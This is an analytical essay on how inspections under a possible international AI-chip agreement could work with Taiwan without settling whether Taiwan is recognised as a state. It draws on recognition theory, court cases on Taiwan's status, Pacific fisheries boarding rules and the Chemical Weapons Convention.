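# Verifying AI agreements between states that do not accept each other's legitimacy

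## Recognition, inspection and where they meet in AI

An international agreement to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Proposals for verification often start from chips, because training the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of specialised processors, which inspectors can count. To count them properly, inspectors would have to visit data centres and chip factories (fabs). Some of these sites are in places whose governments other parties do not accept as legitimate, which raises the question of whose permission the inspectors need, a question that predates AI.

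Taiwan is the main case. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap their stocks of AI chips and let inspectors count them. Factories in Taiwan make many of those chips, so a count that leaves out the island misses a large part of the supply. Neither Washington nor Beijing recognises the government in Taipei as the government of a state. If the inspectors ask Taipei for entry, Beijing can object that they have treated a province as a country. They can ask Beijing instead, but Beijing does not control access to the factories, so Taipei can still turn them away.

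No such agreement exists and the chip count is a thought experiment, but AI safety and Taiwan are already on the same agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected a new dialogue between the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Nine days later, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks and, directly afterwards, for the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. It also reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support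 "Taiwan independence". The report mentions no inspections.

### What recognition is

Recognition is a government's act of accepting that an entity is a state, and so a person in international law, or that a particular government speaks for a state. The legal scholar Hsieh, in *Talking Points*, a lecture on Taiwan's trade agreements, calls it a unilateral political act with legal consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the United States recognised the Republic of China (ROC), which lost the mainland in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, as the legal government of China until 1 January 1979, when it recognised the People's Republic of China (PRC) in Beijing instead. Hsieh remarks that textbooks therefore usually discuss Taiwan under recognition of governments, although what matters in legal practice today is whether others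 can treat Taiwan as if it were a state. A government can also recognise a state or another government through its conduct, for instance by concluding a treaty, and courts have sometimes had to decide whether a government had done so.

Under the declaratory theory, an entity is a state if it meets certain factual conditions, and recognition only acknowledges this. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Hsieh reports that international lawyers generally accept this theory. If statehood depends on facts, a visit by inspectors cannot create a state, so on its face the theory ought to calm fears about inspections. The last condition complicates matters, because an entity shows its capacity for foreign relations by having them, and a verification agreement would be one. Hsieh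 makes a similar argument about a trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan signed in 2023. Beijing afterwards warned Washington against official agreements or agreements with implications for sovereignty, and Hsieh takes the warning as an admission that the trade agreement strengthened Taiwan's capacity to enter into relations. This reading is a stretch, because a government can protest against an act precisely in order to deny it any effect.

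Under the constitutive theory, an entity that no other state recognises is not a state, however well it governs itself. Few international lawyers still hold this theory, but scholars of international relations do, which surprises Hsieh. These scholars argue that states struggle for identity and status as well as security, so recognition shapes how they behave. They also think recognition comes in degrees. Lawyers mostly treat it as a yes-or-no matter. The International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia allows a narrow exception, under which other states may accept some acts of a regime they refuse to recognise, such as registering births and marriages.

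For inspections, the disagreement over whether recognition comes in degrees probably matters more than the one over what makes a state. If recognition is all or nothing, a well-drafted agreement can avoid granting it. If it comes in degrees, every signature and letterhead brings Taiwan a little closer to full recognition, and Beijing has a reason to contest each of them. Hsieh takes a middle position, arguing that it would be an exaggeration to say that all of Taiwan's nine free-trade-style agreements and thirty-odd investment agreements imply recognition, but that together they blur the line between recognition and non-recognition.

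### Four kinds of dispute

Governments dispute different aspects of each other's legitimacy. Some deny that the other party is a state at all. As of September 2025, 157 of the 193 members of the United Nations recognised Palestine as a state and the rest did not, so an inspectorate that listed Palestine among its member states would contradict some of its other members.

When rival governments claim to represent the same state, nobody doubts that the state exists, but accepting one government's signature means refusing the other's. The Republic of China held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 recognised the representatives of the People's Republic of China as the only legitimate ones and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the Republic of China's president.

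Disputed territory is a narrower problem than non-recognition. India and Pakistan recognise each other, but both claim Kashmir. They could sign an AI agreement without difficulty, and a dispute would arise only if one of them listed a data centre in Kashmir among its sites. If a state has annexed the land illegally, other states also have a duty not to recognise the annexation.

Other states are hostile but recognise each other, as the United States and China do. Their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, while the two countries competed openly for the lead in AI. Secrecy, espionage and the temptation to cheat would make an agreement between them hard to verify. But each accepts that the other can sign a treaty, admit inspectors to its own territory and answer for a breach, so an American inspection of a data centre in Shenzhen would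 not call China's authority there into question.

The dispute between China and Taiwan involves both denied statehood and rival governments. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that a new government replaced the old one within the same country in 1949, leaving China's sovereignty and borders unchanged. On this account, the PRC took over everything the ROC had held, including Taiwan, and Resolution 2758 settled who represents all of China. The ministry also argues that Taiwan is part of China and not a sovereign state, so it has no right to send representatives to the United Nations. It cites opinions from the UN's legal office that the authorities in Taipei have no form of government status, which would matter a good deal if a UN body ever ran the inspections.

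Taiwan's Presidential Office describes Taiwan as a sovereign, independent and democratic nation and holds that the ROC and the PRC "are not subordinate to each other". *ROC not subordinate to PRC, Lai says* (Chen and Khan, 2026) reports that President Lai Ching-te defined Taiwanese independence in these terms. Under his definition, independence is Taiwan's present status rather than a plan. Taiwan's foreign ministry answered Beijing's position paper within a day, saying that Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan or give the PRC the right to represent it (Focus Taiwan, 2025). Beijing does not deny the omission, but argues that the drafters could not have named the ROC's government or the Taiwan authorities because the ROC had already lost any authority to act for China.

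Neither side has moved much since. Lai said on Taiwan's National Day in October 2026 that Taiwan was open to exchanges but would not accept subordination, and Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office answered that there is only one China and Taiwan is part of it (*Taiwan won't give up freedom, Lai says; Beijing slams 'ulterior motives'*, 2026). Taipei's position could change with its government. The Kuomintang, the main opposition party, remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland, and Taiwan elects its next president in January 2028.

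Washington's position differs from both Beijing's and Taipei's. It recognises the PRC as "the sole legal Government of China". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) explains that Washington only "acknowledges" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. In 1982 it assured Taipei that it had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty over the island. So Beijing and Taipei disagree about whose territory a Taiwanese chip factory stands on, and Washington takes no position. Taiwan's government is a disputed authority, meaning one that controls territory while another party denies its statehood or its right to govern. China is the claimant state.

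### What inspectors would check

Verification usually begins with declarations. Each party declares how many chips of each type it has, which buildings they are in and which factories made them, and the rest of the process checks that declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods of detecting violations by how much cooperation each needs. National technical means need little or none. A state can use satellites to look for heat from undeclared data centres, estimate power use, follow customs records and large payments, or listen to whistleblowers. Access-dependent methods are visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the host's approval. Hardware-dependent methods need rules about the chips, so that a chip can report its location or a forbidden use.

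MIRI's *Summary* of a longer technical paper describes an inspection visit to a data centre. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) The inspectors count the chips, check them for tampering, audit the site's security and set up cameras for continuous monitoring. Current technology would allow all of this almost immediately. Finding out what the chips are doing takes more work. The data centre has to log their activity for later audit, and the verifiers re-run a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust.

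Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors at a chip factory would establish how many chips it produces and whether they conform to any agreed rules on hardware. These visits complement data-centre inspections, which count only the chips at sites that a party has declared or that someone has found. A gap between that count and the factory's total output would suggest that there are chips elsewhere. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain has narrow bottlenecks that are easier to secure. This is sensible advice, but one of those bottlenecks is in Taiwan, where it is politically hardest to send inspectors.

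Remote checks might replace some of the visits. For example, a chip can exchange signals with several distant servers, and the delays indicate roughly where it is. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

Wasil and colleagues note that governments may find on-site inspections intrusive and worry about sovereignty, in the sense that a state may be reluctant to let foreigners in. Their access-dependent methods require approval from "the nation suspected of unauthorized activities". The parties must therefore agree which nation that is, and they do not agree when the site is a factory in Taiwan.

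### Seven points at which an inspection raises status

An inspection is a series of small official acts, each of which presupposes that someone has the authority to perform it. In an inspection involving Taiwan, for example, the question of status comes up at seven points.

1. Who signs. Hsieh counts about 370 agreements between the United States and Taiwan since 1979. Two offices concluded them: the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in Washington. The 2023 trade agreement went further and let both offices delegate their powers to government agencies. An AI agreement could copy either model. Beijing could also sign on Taiwan's behalf, and would then be making promises about factories it does not control.

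2. What the text calls the parties. Many agreements with Taiwan, Hsieh notes, use "authorities" where others have "state", and "agreement" or "arrangement" in place of "treaty". Places need names too. The American defence treaty of 1954 covered Taiwan and Penghu but not Kinmen and Matsu, which lie close to the Chinese coast, and the 2023 trade agreement avoided the issue by defining the territory as whatever Taiwan's representative office represents. An annex that lists chip factories by address has to name a country or leave the line blank.

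3. Who invites. An invitation expresses legal consent. If it comes from Taipei, it implies that Taipei may decide which foreign officials enter; if it comes from Beijing, it implies that Beijing may. The company that owns the plant could issue it instead, but then the inspection rests on a private contract.

4. Who admits the inspectors. Admission means a visa, a border desk and a pass at the gate, and only the government in control can provide these. Beijing can invite inspectors to Taiwan but has no means of letting them in. Any design that puts people on the ground needs Taipei's cooperation, whatever the text calls Taipei.

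5. Who grants them immunity. Without protection from arrest and from searches of their notes and instruments, inspectors work at the host's mercy. Hsieh counts immunities and diplomatic privileges among the main practical benefits of recognition; lacking it, Taiwan has had to negotiate with each host country over such things as its diplomats' taxes and the diplomatic bag. Inspectors in Taiwan would have the reverse problem, since they would depend on a grant of immunity from a government whose power to make one Beijing denies.

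6. Who receives the report. A copy addressed to Taipei treats it as a party, while a report that goes only to Beijing treats the factory as a local matter. There is also a security problem. The findings would include production figures for Taiwan's most valuable industry, and Beijing has never renounced the use of force against the island.

7. Who rules on a breach. Suppose that a factory's records and the inspectors' count differ by ten thousand chips. If Beijing has to answer for the gap, it takes responsibility for a plant it does not run. If Taipei answers, it has obligations and a hearing like any other party, and a tribunal open only to states would shut it out. So far, Hsieh says, no government with an agreement of this sort has challenged its binding force; they all treat the texts as if they were binding. Trading partners have a steady interest in keeping that up. A government facing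 an accusation of hiding AI chips might discover that a paper between two nonprofit offices binds nobody.

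## The view that careful wording keeps inspection and recognition apart

Lawyers who draft agreements with Taiwan have already worked out wording for most of these seven points. They assume that a government recognises another only if it means to, so officials can sign papers, share data and send inspectors as long as nothing they write or do shows an intention to recognise the other government. If they are right, the status of a Taiwanese chip factory is a fairly ordinary drafting problem.

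### Recognition needs intent

Implied recognition has the same legal effect as a formal declaration. A government that unintentionally recognised Taiwan would owe it sovereign immunity in its courts, as Hsieh points out. Lawyers are therefore slow to conclude that recognition has been implied. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Civil Aeronautics Administration v Singapore Airlines Ltd* (2004) quotes the treatise *Oppenheim's International Law*, which treats recognition as a matter of intention and warns against inferring it from dealings that do not necessarily reveal that intention. A state does not imply recognition of an authority by attending a conference with it, joining a multilateral treaty alongside it, or signing a bilateral agreement with it "for limited purposes". An agreement to count chips would easily qualify as an agreement for limited purposes.

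Hsieh also argues that governments mostly interpret their own intentions. A government can sign extensive agreements with Taiwan without implying recognition, as long as it says that it upholds its one-China policy. In its strongest form, this view makes accidental recognition almost impossible. A protest from Beijing would not be evidence of what Washington intended. American inspectors could visit a Taiwanese fab every week for ten years, and the United States would still not have recognised Taiwan unless it said so or did something that could only be explained as recognition.

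Courts complicate this, because they sometimes read a government's conduct for themselves.

### A fire in Wuchang

The Ninth Circuit's *Republic of China v. Merchants' Fire Assur. Corporation of New York* (1929) began with a fire at a government telephone building in Wuchang, which a New York company had insured for a department of the Republic of China. After the fire, the Nationalist army captured the city and took over the policy, and the Nationalist government sued for payment in the United States Court for China. The insurer argued that the plaintiff lacked capacity to sue because it was a revolutionary organisation that the United States had not recognised. The court agreed and dismissed the case, although the Nationalists controlled 15 of China's 18 provinces when they sued.

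On 25 July 1928, the American envoy to China signed a commercial treaty with the Nationalist finance minister. The Senate had not ratified the treaty when the appeal judges ruled the following January, but the judges held that it contained "a clear recognition by the Executive Department". They also had a telegram from the Secretary of State confirming that the United States had officially received the Nationalists' envoy. The judges sent the case back to the lower court.

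The Nationalists' lawyer, H. D. Rodger, had asked for much less. His letter of 20 June 1928, reproduced in a U.S. State Department telegram, asked whether Washington would recognise his clients "for the purpose only of filing a suit". An AI inspection agreement would need roughly this kind of recognition, limited to one practical purpose. The treaty superseded his request five weeks later, presumably because American policy had changed rather than because of a mistake in wording.

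The scope of the ruling is debatable. A German law report, *Republic of China v. Merchants' Fire Assurance Corporation of New York* (1931), took it to mean that concluding a treaty with a government recognises it, whether or not ratification follows. On that reading, a verification treaty with Taipei would amount to recognition as soon as it was signed. But a presidential envoy and a minister had openly signed the treaty in that case for their governments. The judges mention no disclaimer, and the executive had told them its position. Hsieh, too, describes the treaty as one factor among several. A later American ruling, *In re Maret*, notes that scholars had criticised the Ninth Circuit's decision. A cautious drafter would still avoid having envoys or ministers sign, and would have the executive's denial of recognition ready in case a court asked for it.

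### One air crash, two courts

On 31 October 2000, a Singapore Airlines jet crashed while taking off from Taipei's international airport. Passengers sued the airline in Singapore and Quebec, and in both places the airline tried to pass liability on to Taiwan's Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran the airport. The agency claimed immunity as a department of a foreign state, so both courts had to decide whether Taiwan was a state for the purposes of immunity.

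Under Singapore's State Immunity Act, a certificate from the foreign ministry is conclusive on whether a country is a state. Lawyers for both sides asked the ministry to certify that Taiwan was a state, and it replied that it was unable to issue the certificate. The agency called the replies ambiguous. The Singapore Court of Appeal took them as a no, and held that judges and the executive must speak with one voice on such a matter.

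The court then asked, for the sake of argument, whether Singapore had recognised Taiwan through its conduct, which included agreements on air services, double taxation, investment and tourism. The judges weighed this conduct against what Singapore had withheld. Taiwan had a trade mission there, later a representative office, but no embassy. When President Lee Teng-hui visited in 1989, there were no flags and no guard of honour. From 1990, when Singapore established relations with Beijing, it no longer let the mission use the title "the Republic of China". The judges concluded that cooperation in a specific area does not imply recognition, and that for implied recognition the acts "must leave no doubt as to the intention to grant it". The ruling is very strong authority for the drafters' position.

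As a fallback, the agency argued that nobody could sue it if Taiwan was not a state. The court rejected this too. Taiwan exists in fact, its government controls territory, and the agency controlled the airport, so the agency had to answer for what happened there. Taipei lost its immunity because it was not recognised, but it was still a legal person. This is fairly encouraging for an inspection agreement, since a court can hold an unrecognised government's agencies to account.

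Less than three months earlier, Judge Marie St-Pierre of the Quebec Superior Court had reached the opposite conclusion. Canada's foreign ministry had also declined to issue a certificate, adding that Canada had a one-China policy and no diplomatic relations with Taiwan. *Chronique de jurisprudence québécoise portant sur le droit international* (Vallée and Morand, 2003) sets out her reasoning. Canada's statute makes a certificate conclusive where one exists, but does not make it the only admissible evidence. Where the ministry issues none, the judge must assess the facts. St-Pierre thought that the legislature had in this way separated the legal question from the political and diplomatic one. She found that Taiwan met all four Montevideo conditions, noting that it belongs to the World Trade Organization and that Canada accepts its passports. Taiwan was therefore a foreign state for the purposes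 of the act and the agency was immune, so the airline lost its claim.

The Singapore judges attributed the difference largely to the wording of the two statutes. The rulings also differ on what immunity is for. The Singapore judges saw it as an expression of respect between states that recognise each other, so it does not apply without recognition. St-Pierre applied the declaratory theory and treated statehood as a question of fact. She found that immunity did not depend on recognition, and she did not find that Canada had recognised Taiwan by implication.

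The Quebec ruling is more awkward for the drafters than the 1929 ruling. Canada's diplomats restated the one-China policy in the same letter that refused the certificate, but the judge still decided for herself, based partly on routine dealings such as accepting passports. An inspection agreement would be another routine dealing. However, the only consequence in Quebec was that an airline lost one claim, and the court confined its finding to that case, according to testimony to Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca.

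A court may read even the word "state" in a way its drafters did not expect. In an English patent case reported in 1970, which the Singapore judges discuss, the Foreign Office certified that Britain did not recognise North Korea. The court held that North Korea was still a "state" under the Patents Act, because the act's use of the word did not depend on recognition. Anyone who writes "state" into an AI agreement, or into the national law that carries it out, may be leaving a judge to decide what it means.

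### The drafters' methods

In a saving clause, the parties agree that nothing in their agreement changes anyone's legal position on status. In an AI agreement it might read: "No act under this agreement, including the admission of inspectors, affects any party's position on the status of any territory or authority." Implied recognition depends on intention, so a written denial of that intention is very strong evidence against recognition. But all the parties have to sign the same denial. Hsieh observes that trade and investment agreements with Taiwan usually leave out the one-China policy. Governments declare it separately, and Taipei would presumably refuse to sign a text that contained it. Taipei might accept a neutral clause like the one above, but Beijing would then be accepting in writing that Taiwan's status is a matter on which the parties have positions.

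A treaty can name several depositaries, which are the governments or organisations that keep the original and collect signatures and ratifications. An authority can then file its papers with a depositary that recognises it, and the others do not have to accept documents from a government they do not recognise. This fits the *Oppenheim* rule that joining a multilateral treaty alongside an unrecognised authority does not imply recognising it. But the method only works if at least one depositary recognises the authority. For Taiwan, that rules out both Washington and Beijing, and there are fewer and fewer alternatives. Hsieh counts ten countries that Beijing has persuaded to switch recognition since 2016.

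**Private offices.** The United States and Taiwan have made roughly 370 agreements since 1979 through private offices, avoiding the official envoy's signature that counted for so much in 1929. The private form has become less convincing. Hsieh notes that the 2023 trade agreement, a contract between two nonprofits, refers to Taiwan's president and to its agencies for defence and foreign affairs. But if intention is what counts, even an unconvincing private form is enough, because its purpose is to show that the signatories did not mean to recognise anyone.

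When a recognised state controls an unrecognised authority, outsiders can deal with that state. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Ciskei, one of apartheid South Africa's nominally independent homelands. Britain did not recognise Ciskei, but the court held that it could be sued as a subordinate body of South Africa, which Britain did recognise. Inspectors could seek entry to a site on the same basis. This method does not work in Taiwan, because no outside power controls the island. Treating Taipei as a subordinate of Beijing would concede the claim that President Lai denies, and Beijing could not give inspectors access to the factory anyway.

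Some agreements use a substitute name for a party, most commonly "authorities" instead of "state". The practice has gone furthest in fisheries, where the rules for physical inspection use a substitute name.

### Boarding fishing vessels in the Pacific

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) manages tuna and other migratory fish across a large part of the Pacific. Its 2006 boarding rules allow one party's inspectors to board another's fishing vessels on the high seas. WCPFC's *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) reproduces these rules with a small change that South Korea suggested. The right to board belongs to each "Contracting Party". Taiwan takes part as a "Fishing Entity" instead, and the commission lists it as Chinese Taipei.

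A state therefore has to opt in before the rules apply between it and Taiwan. Under paragraph 6, they apply in full "as between a Contracting Party and a Fishing Entity" once the contracting party notifies the commission to that effect, unless the commission decides otherwise. WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection* lists seven such notifications: New Zealand and the Cook Islands in 2008, the United States, Japan and France in 2009, Australia in 2010 and Canada in 2023. For six of the seven, it also lists a letter from Chinese Taipei in return. These letters to a secretariat take the place of a bilateral treaty that would otherwise be needed. WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2007) explains that the operational guidelines also cover the fishing entity once a state has made the notification. Taiwan has its own ships on the commission's register of inspection vessels,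 so it can carry out inspections as well as receive them.

The inspectors act in the commission's name. Their ship flies the commission's flag, and their identity cards authorise them to inspect under its auspices. Before boarding, they tell the master that they intend to inspect under the commission's authority, and they notify the authorities responsible for the vessel. They may examine the licence, gear, catch and records, and must finish within four hours unless they find evidence of a serious violation. If the master refuses, his own authorities must direct him to accept the inspection. If he still refuses, they suspend the vessel's authorisation to fish and order it back to port.

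The full report goes to the vessel's authorities and the commission, normally within three working days. After a serious violation, the vessel's authorities either investigate themselves or authorise the inspecting side to complete the investigation. The vessel's authorities must also treat interference with an inspector as if it had happened within their own exclusive jurisdiction. This gives inspectors some protection without anyone having to grant them immunity.

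This procedure addresses most of the seven points, mainly through its use of the word "authorities". The rules define a fishing vessel's authorities as those of the commission member under whose jurisdiction it operates, so nobody has to write down whether that member is a state.

The careful wording is not used everywhere. A draft script for boarding parties in the 2007 paper has the inspector ask which country's flag the vessel flies and promise a copy of the report to the enforcement authorities "of your country". When Taiwan's Fisheries Agency (2014) updated the details of its inspection vessels, it wrote to the commission on the letterhead of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Regulations from Taiwan's Coast Guard Administration (2018) limit boardings to vessels whose countries have agreed to apply the procedures with the "Republic of China", a name not used in the commission's lists.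 A paper of the CCSBT, the commission for southern bluefin tuna, contains the same opt-in clause nearly word for word. Inspections go ahead even though each side uses its own terms in its own documents. After the New Zealand navy inspected a Taiwanese vessel, the Yi Rong No. 6, Taiwan's Fisheries Agency answered that it has an obligation to require its vessels to accept such boardings, according to FiskerForum's *Taiwanese fishing vessels accept NZs high seas boarding and inspection*.

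China is not among the seven, so going by the commission's list, the rules do not apply between China and Taiwan. China does have inspection ships. A 2025 Reuters report in the Inquirer says it registered 26 coast guard vessels in 2024, although the commission had received no notice of a Chinese inspection. The wording has made inspection possible between Taiwan and governments that were willing to cooperate with it anyway, but it has left out the one relationship where the two sides contest each other's authority.

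In July 2026 a senior Taiwanese coast guard official told ships off the east coast to ignore any Chinese demand to board, according to Reuters' *Taiwan ships should ignore boarding requests by China coast guard, Taipei*. China had sent ships there the month before for what it called a law-enforcement operation, though neither side reported any boarding requests. A Chinese boarding would physically resemble New Zealand's, but New Zealand's inspectors used the commission's authority, whereas Chinese officers would be asserting their own. This contrast favours the drafters' view, since it suggests that the stated legal basis changes what an inspection means to the people who undergo it.

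A chip factory would be harder to inspect than a fishing vessel. No state owns the high seas, so inspectors there need consent only to board the vessel. A Taiwanese fab stands on land that Beijing claims and Taipei governs, and inspectors have to cross a border to reach it. An AI agreement could copy the opt-in letter almost unchanged, but it would also need rules on entering territory, which the fisheries commission never had to write.

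### Whether the papers bind anyone

Two nonprofit offices can sign an agreement that their governments then have to keep. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as an agreement between states, but Hsieh notes that it also envisages agreements with other subjects of international law. The International Court of Justice has treated even the minutes of a meeting as a treaty where they were binding in character. So a private signature does not make an agreement worthless, but the drafters still face a dilemma. Hsieh also argues that only a treaty can trigger implied recognition, and a detailed text with firm duties and a procedure for breaches would deter cheating better than a loose one but would look more like a treaty. The solution again depends on intention, because governments can mean to bind themselves without meaning to recognise each other, provided that they make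 both clear.

Domestic legislation is a firmer basis for such agreements. The 1946 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and the Republic of China remains in force under the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed after President Carter withdrew recognition. Congress also passed a law to implement the 2023 trade agreement, and Hsieh says President Trump therefore cannot abandon it. Each legislature could likewise implement an AI inspection agreement by ordering its own agencies to admit inspectors and hand over production records. The duty would then rest on a statute, whatever a court decided about the offices' signatures. But legislatures can be slow. The United States and Taiwan signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026, and by May Taiwan's legislature had not voted on it. A later majority can also repeal a statute, and the statute gives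 the other side no remedy if that happens.

Changes of government have damaged existing agreements less than one might expect. Panama broke off relations with Taiwan in 2017, and their free trade agreement remained in operation. But both sides benefit from keeping a trade agreement going. If governments interpret their own intentions, a new government can restate them, so a disclaimer of recognition lasts only as long as later governments are willing to repeat it.

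Beijing has already changed how it interprets Taiwan's agreements with other governments. Hsieh says Beijing accepted Taiwan's agreements with New Zealand and Singapore while Ma Ying-jeou was president. A memoir by a former Taiwanese foreign minister describes what Hsieh calls an implicit endorsement of the Singapore agreement by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. Under Ma's successors, Tsai Ing-wen and Lai Ching-te, Beijing has not tolerated any agreement with Taiwan. On this account, Beijing's reaction depended on who governed in Taipei, so careful wording could not have determined it.

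Unlike a trade agreement between Singapore and Taiwan, a chip agreement would need Beijing as a party. If Beijing signed a text with a neutral saving clause, it could hardly claim afterwards that the other parties had recognised Taiwan by carrying out the agreement. But the clause would not stop Beijing from withdrawing its cooperation after a Taiwanese election.

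## The view that inspection itself confers standing

Beijing would have a reason to refuse even a neutral saving clause. A claimant state can argue that inspection consists of official acts, which take place whatever the signatories meant, while the drafters judge an agreement by what they meant. To admit foreign inspectors, a government has to control a border and decide who crosses it. To sign, it has to bind the agencies and companies under it, and to report, it has to speak for a territory. If Taipei does these things every month for ten years, there is a record of Taipei governing and of foreign officials relying on it, even if a saving clause states that nobody intended to recognise Taiwan.

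Most international lawyers think statehood depends on facts, and if it does, a record of inspections is relevant to it. The Quebec judge who found Taiwan to be a state for purposes of immunity relied partly on Canada's acceptance of its passports. A later judge could rely on inspection reports in the same way.

Beijing's use of this argument is in some tension with its position that Taiwan is legally part of China. If that position is right, no number of inspections could make Taiwan a state, and Beijing could safely ignore them. But foreign courts and governments may not share Beijing's view, and they may interpret a claimant's silence as acceptance, which lawyers call acquiescence. So Beijing has a reason to protest early and over small things.

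### What Beijing objects to

According to Hsieh, Beijing warned Washington after the 2023 trade agreement against any agreement of an "official nature". Read strictly, the warning covers any inspection agreement that officials carry out, however technical its contents.

Beijing's policy on international bodies is less strict. Its Taiwan Affairs Office explained the policy in China Daily's *Q&A* (2025). Under this policy, Taiwan cannot be a full member of an organisation that admits only sovereign states. It can join organisations that also admit regions, such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, as "Chinese Taipei" under arrangements that Beijing tailors to each case. The office describes its approach to non-governmental bodies, such as the International Olympic Committee, as pragmatic. Beijing's response to Taiwan's participation in an AI agreement would therefore depend a good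 deal on whether the inspectorate's founding text reserved membership for states.

Even an observer's seat can imply statehood. In 2009, the year Taiwan began attending the World Health Assembly, the World Health Organization's governing body, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2009) compared the kinds of observer. The Vatican attends as a non-member state. The commentary argued that Beijing could hardly accept such a seat for Taiwan because it would be a form of dual recognition, which Taipei had also rejected. The Palestinian seat avoided the question of statehood and left the matter ambiguous for both sides.

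### Whether small acts add up

Hsieh's work on trade agreements gives the claimant's argument some academic support. He finds that the 2023 agreement covers the main conditions for statehood, and that its committees turn the talks between the two sides into a standing institution. He thinks this goes far beyond what the Namibia opinion allowed. A chip inspection agreement would do much the same, since it would list sites, name the agencies that admit inspectors and probably set up a committee to discuss discrepancies.

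But Hsieh stops well short of Beijing's conclusion. He argues that Taiwan's agreements blur the line to recognition only when taken together, and that no single agreement has to cross it. He also thinks Taipei signs them mainly to protect trade and investment rather than to gain status, though they bring some legal recognition too.

It is hard to say how much any one agreement adds. According to Hsieh, the international relations scholars who believe in degrees of recognition admit that they have trouble measuring them. It also isn't obvious whether to count agreements or visits. Hsieh looks at agreements, and an inspection agreement is one agreement however many visits take place under it. Under the argument from a record of official acts, each visit would count, and weekly visits for ten years would make about 520.

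The evidence that such acts together amount to legal recognition is fairly weak. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered many agreements with Taiwan and found that they did not amount to recognition. None of the seven governments that apply the Pacific boarding rules with Taiwan recognises it.

Beijing acts as though repeated statements carry political weight. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 51 countries that had signed statements endorsing Beijing's "One China principle" by February 2023, and 119 by January 2025. Beijing would be unlikely to collect such statements if it thought only formal recognition mattered.

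### Taipei's objection

Taipei can make the reverse argument, that if Beijing invites the inspectors or forwards Taiwan's declarations, every inspection adds to a record of Taiwan being treated as a subordinate part of China.

Beijing already has a model for this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Hong Kong and Macao regulate their own chemical trade but submit their declarations through the central government, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). This arrangement is sensible for a region that accepts Beijing's authority, but Taipei would concede the whole dispute by submitting its declarations that way. An official Chinese report on the convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, states explicitly that "Chinese Taipei" is an inseparable part of China and has to implement the convention on the basis of the one-China policy.

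Taipei has been more flexible about names than about lines of authority. When China joined the Asian Development Bank in 1986, Taiwan stayed on as "Taipei, China". According to the encyclopedia article *Taiwan and the United Nations*, Taiwan stopped taking part in Interpol, the international police organisation, when China joined in 1984, and Beijing's conditions would make it "Taiwan, China", a part of the Chinese delegation with no vote. An AI agreement could perhaps adopt the bank's solution, but Taipei would be much less willing to accept a place in another party's delegation.

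### Dealing with repressive governments

Another objection is that an agreement can make a repressive government look respectable, even if nobody doubts its statehood. Its leaders get a signing ceremony and are counted among the responsible powers, while the other parties have a reason to keep quiet about political prisoners, since they could lose access to the sites if they speak up. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, critics would raise this objection about Beijing. A saving clause doesn't help, because the objection concerns moral standing rather than a legal position that a party could reserve.

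The natural reply is that inspection expresses distrust. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and he did not have to praise the Soviet system to sign the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites.

This works better for missiles than for data centres. A missile site has little effect on the people who live near it, whereas a government may use a data centre to watch or censor its population. Inspectors who count the chips and report that the site complies would then be certifying a site used for repression. The agreement could limit them to certifying the number and type of chips, but the government might still present their report as approval of how it uses the site.

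### Taiwan and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Taiwan's exclusion from the Chemical Weapons Convention is the main case of a dispute over status keeping inspectors away. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Taiwan cannot join, the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, so inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) don't cover its plants. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants to check whether the owners' declarations are accurate and to look for undeclared warfare agents and diversion of controlled chemicals, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. China, by contrast, had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025.

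Staying outside the convention also restricts a state's trade. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by how easily someone could turn them into weapons and how much civilian use they have. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which parties may not sell to non-parties. Schedule 2 contains ingredients for products such as medicines, pesticides and dyes, and parties stopped trading these with non-parties in April 2000. The American rule, *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bans both selling and buying. Parties may sell Schedule 3 chemicals, which have wider industrial uses, to non-parties if the importing government certifies what the buyer will do with them.

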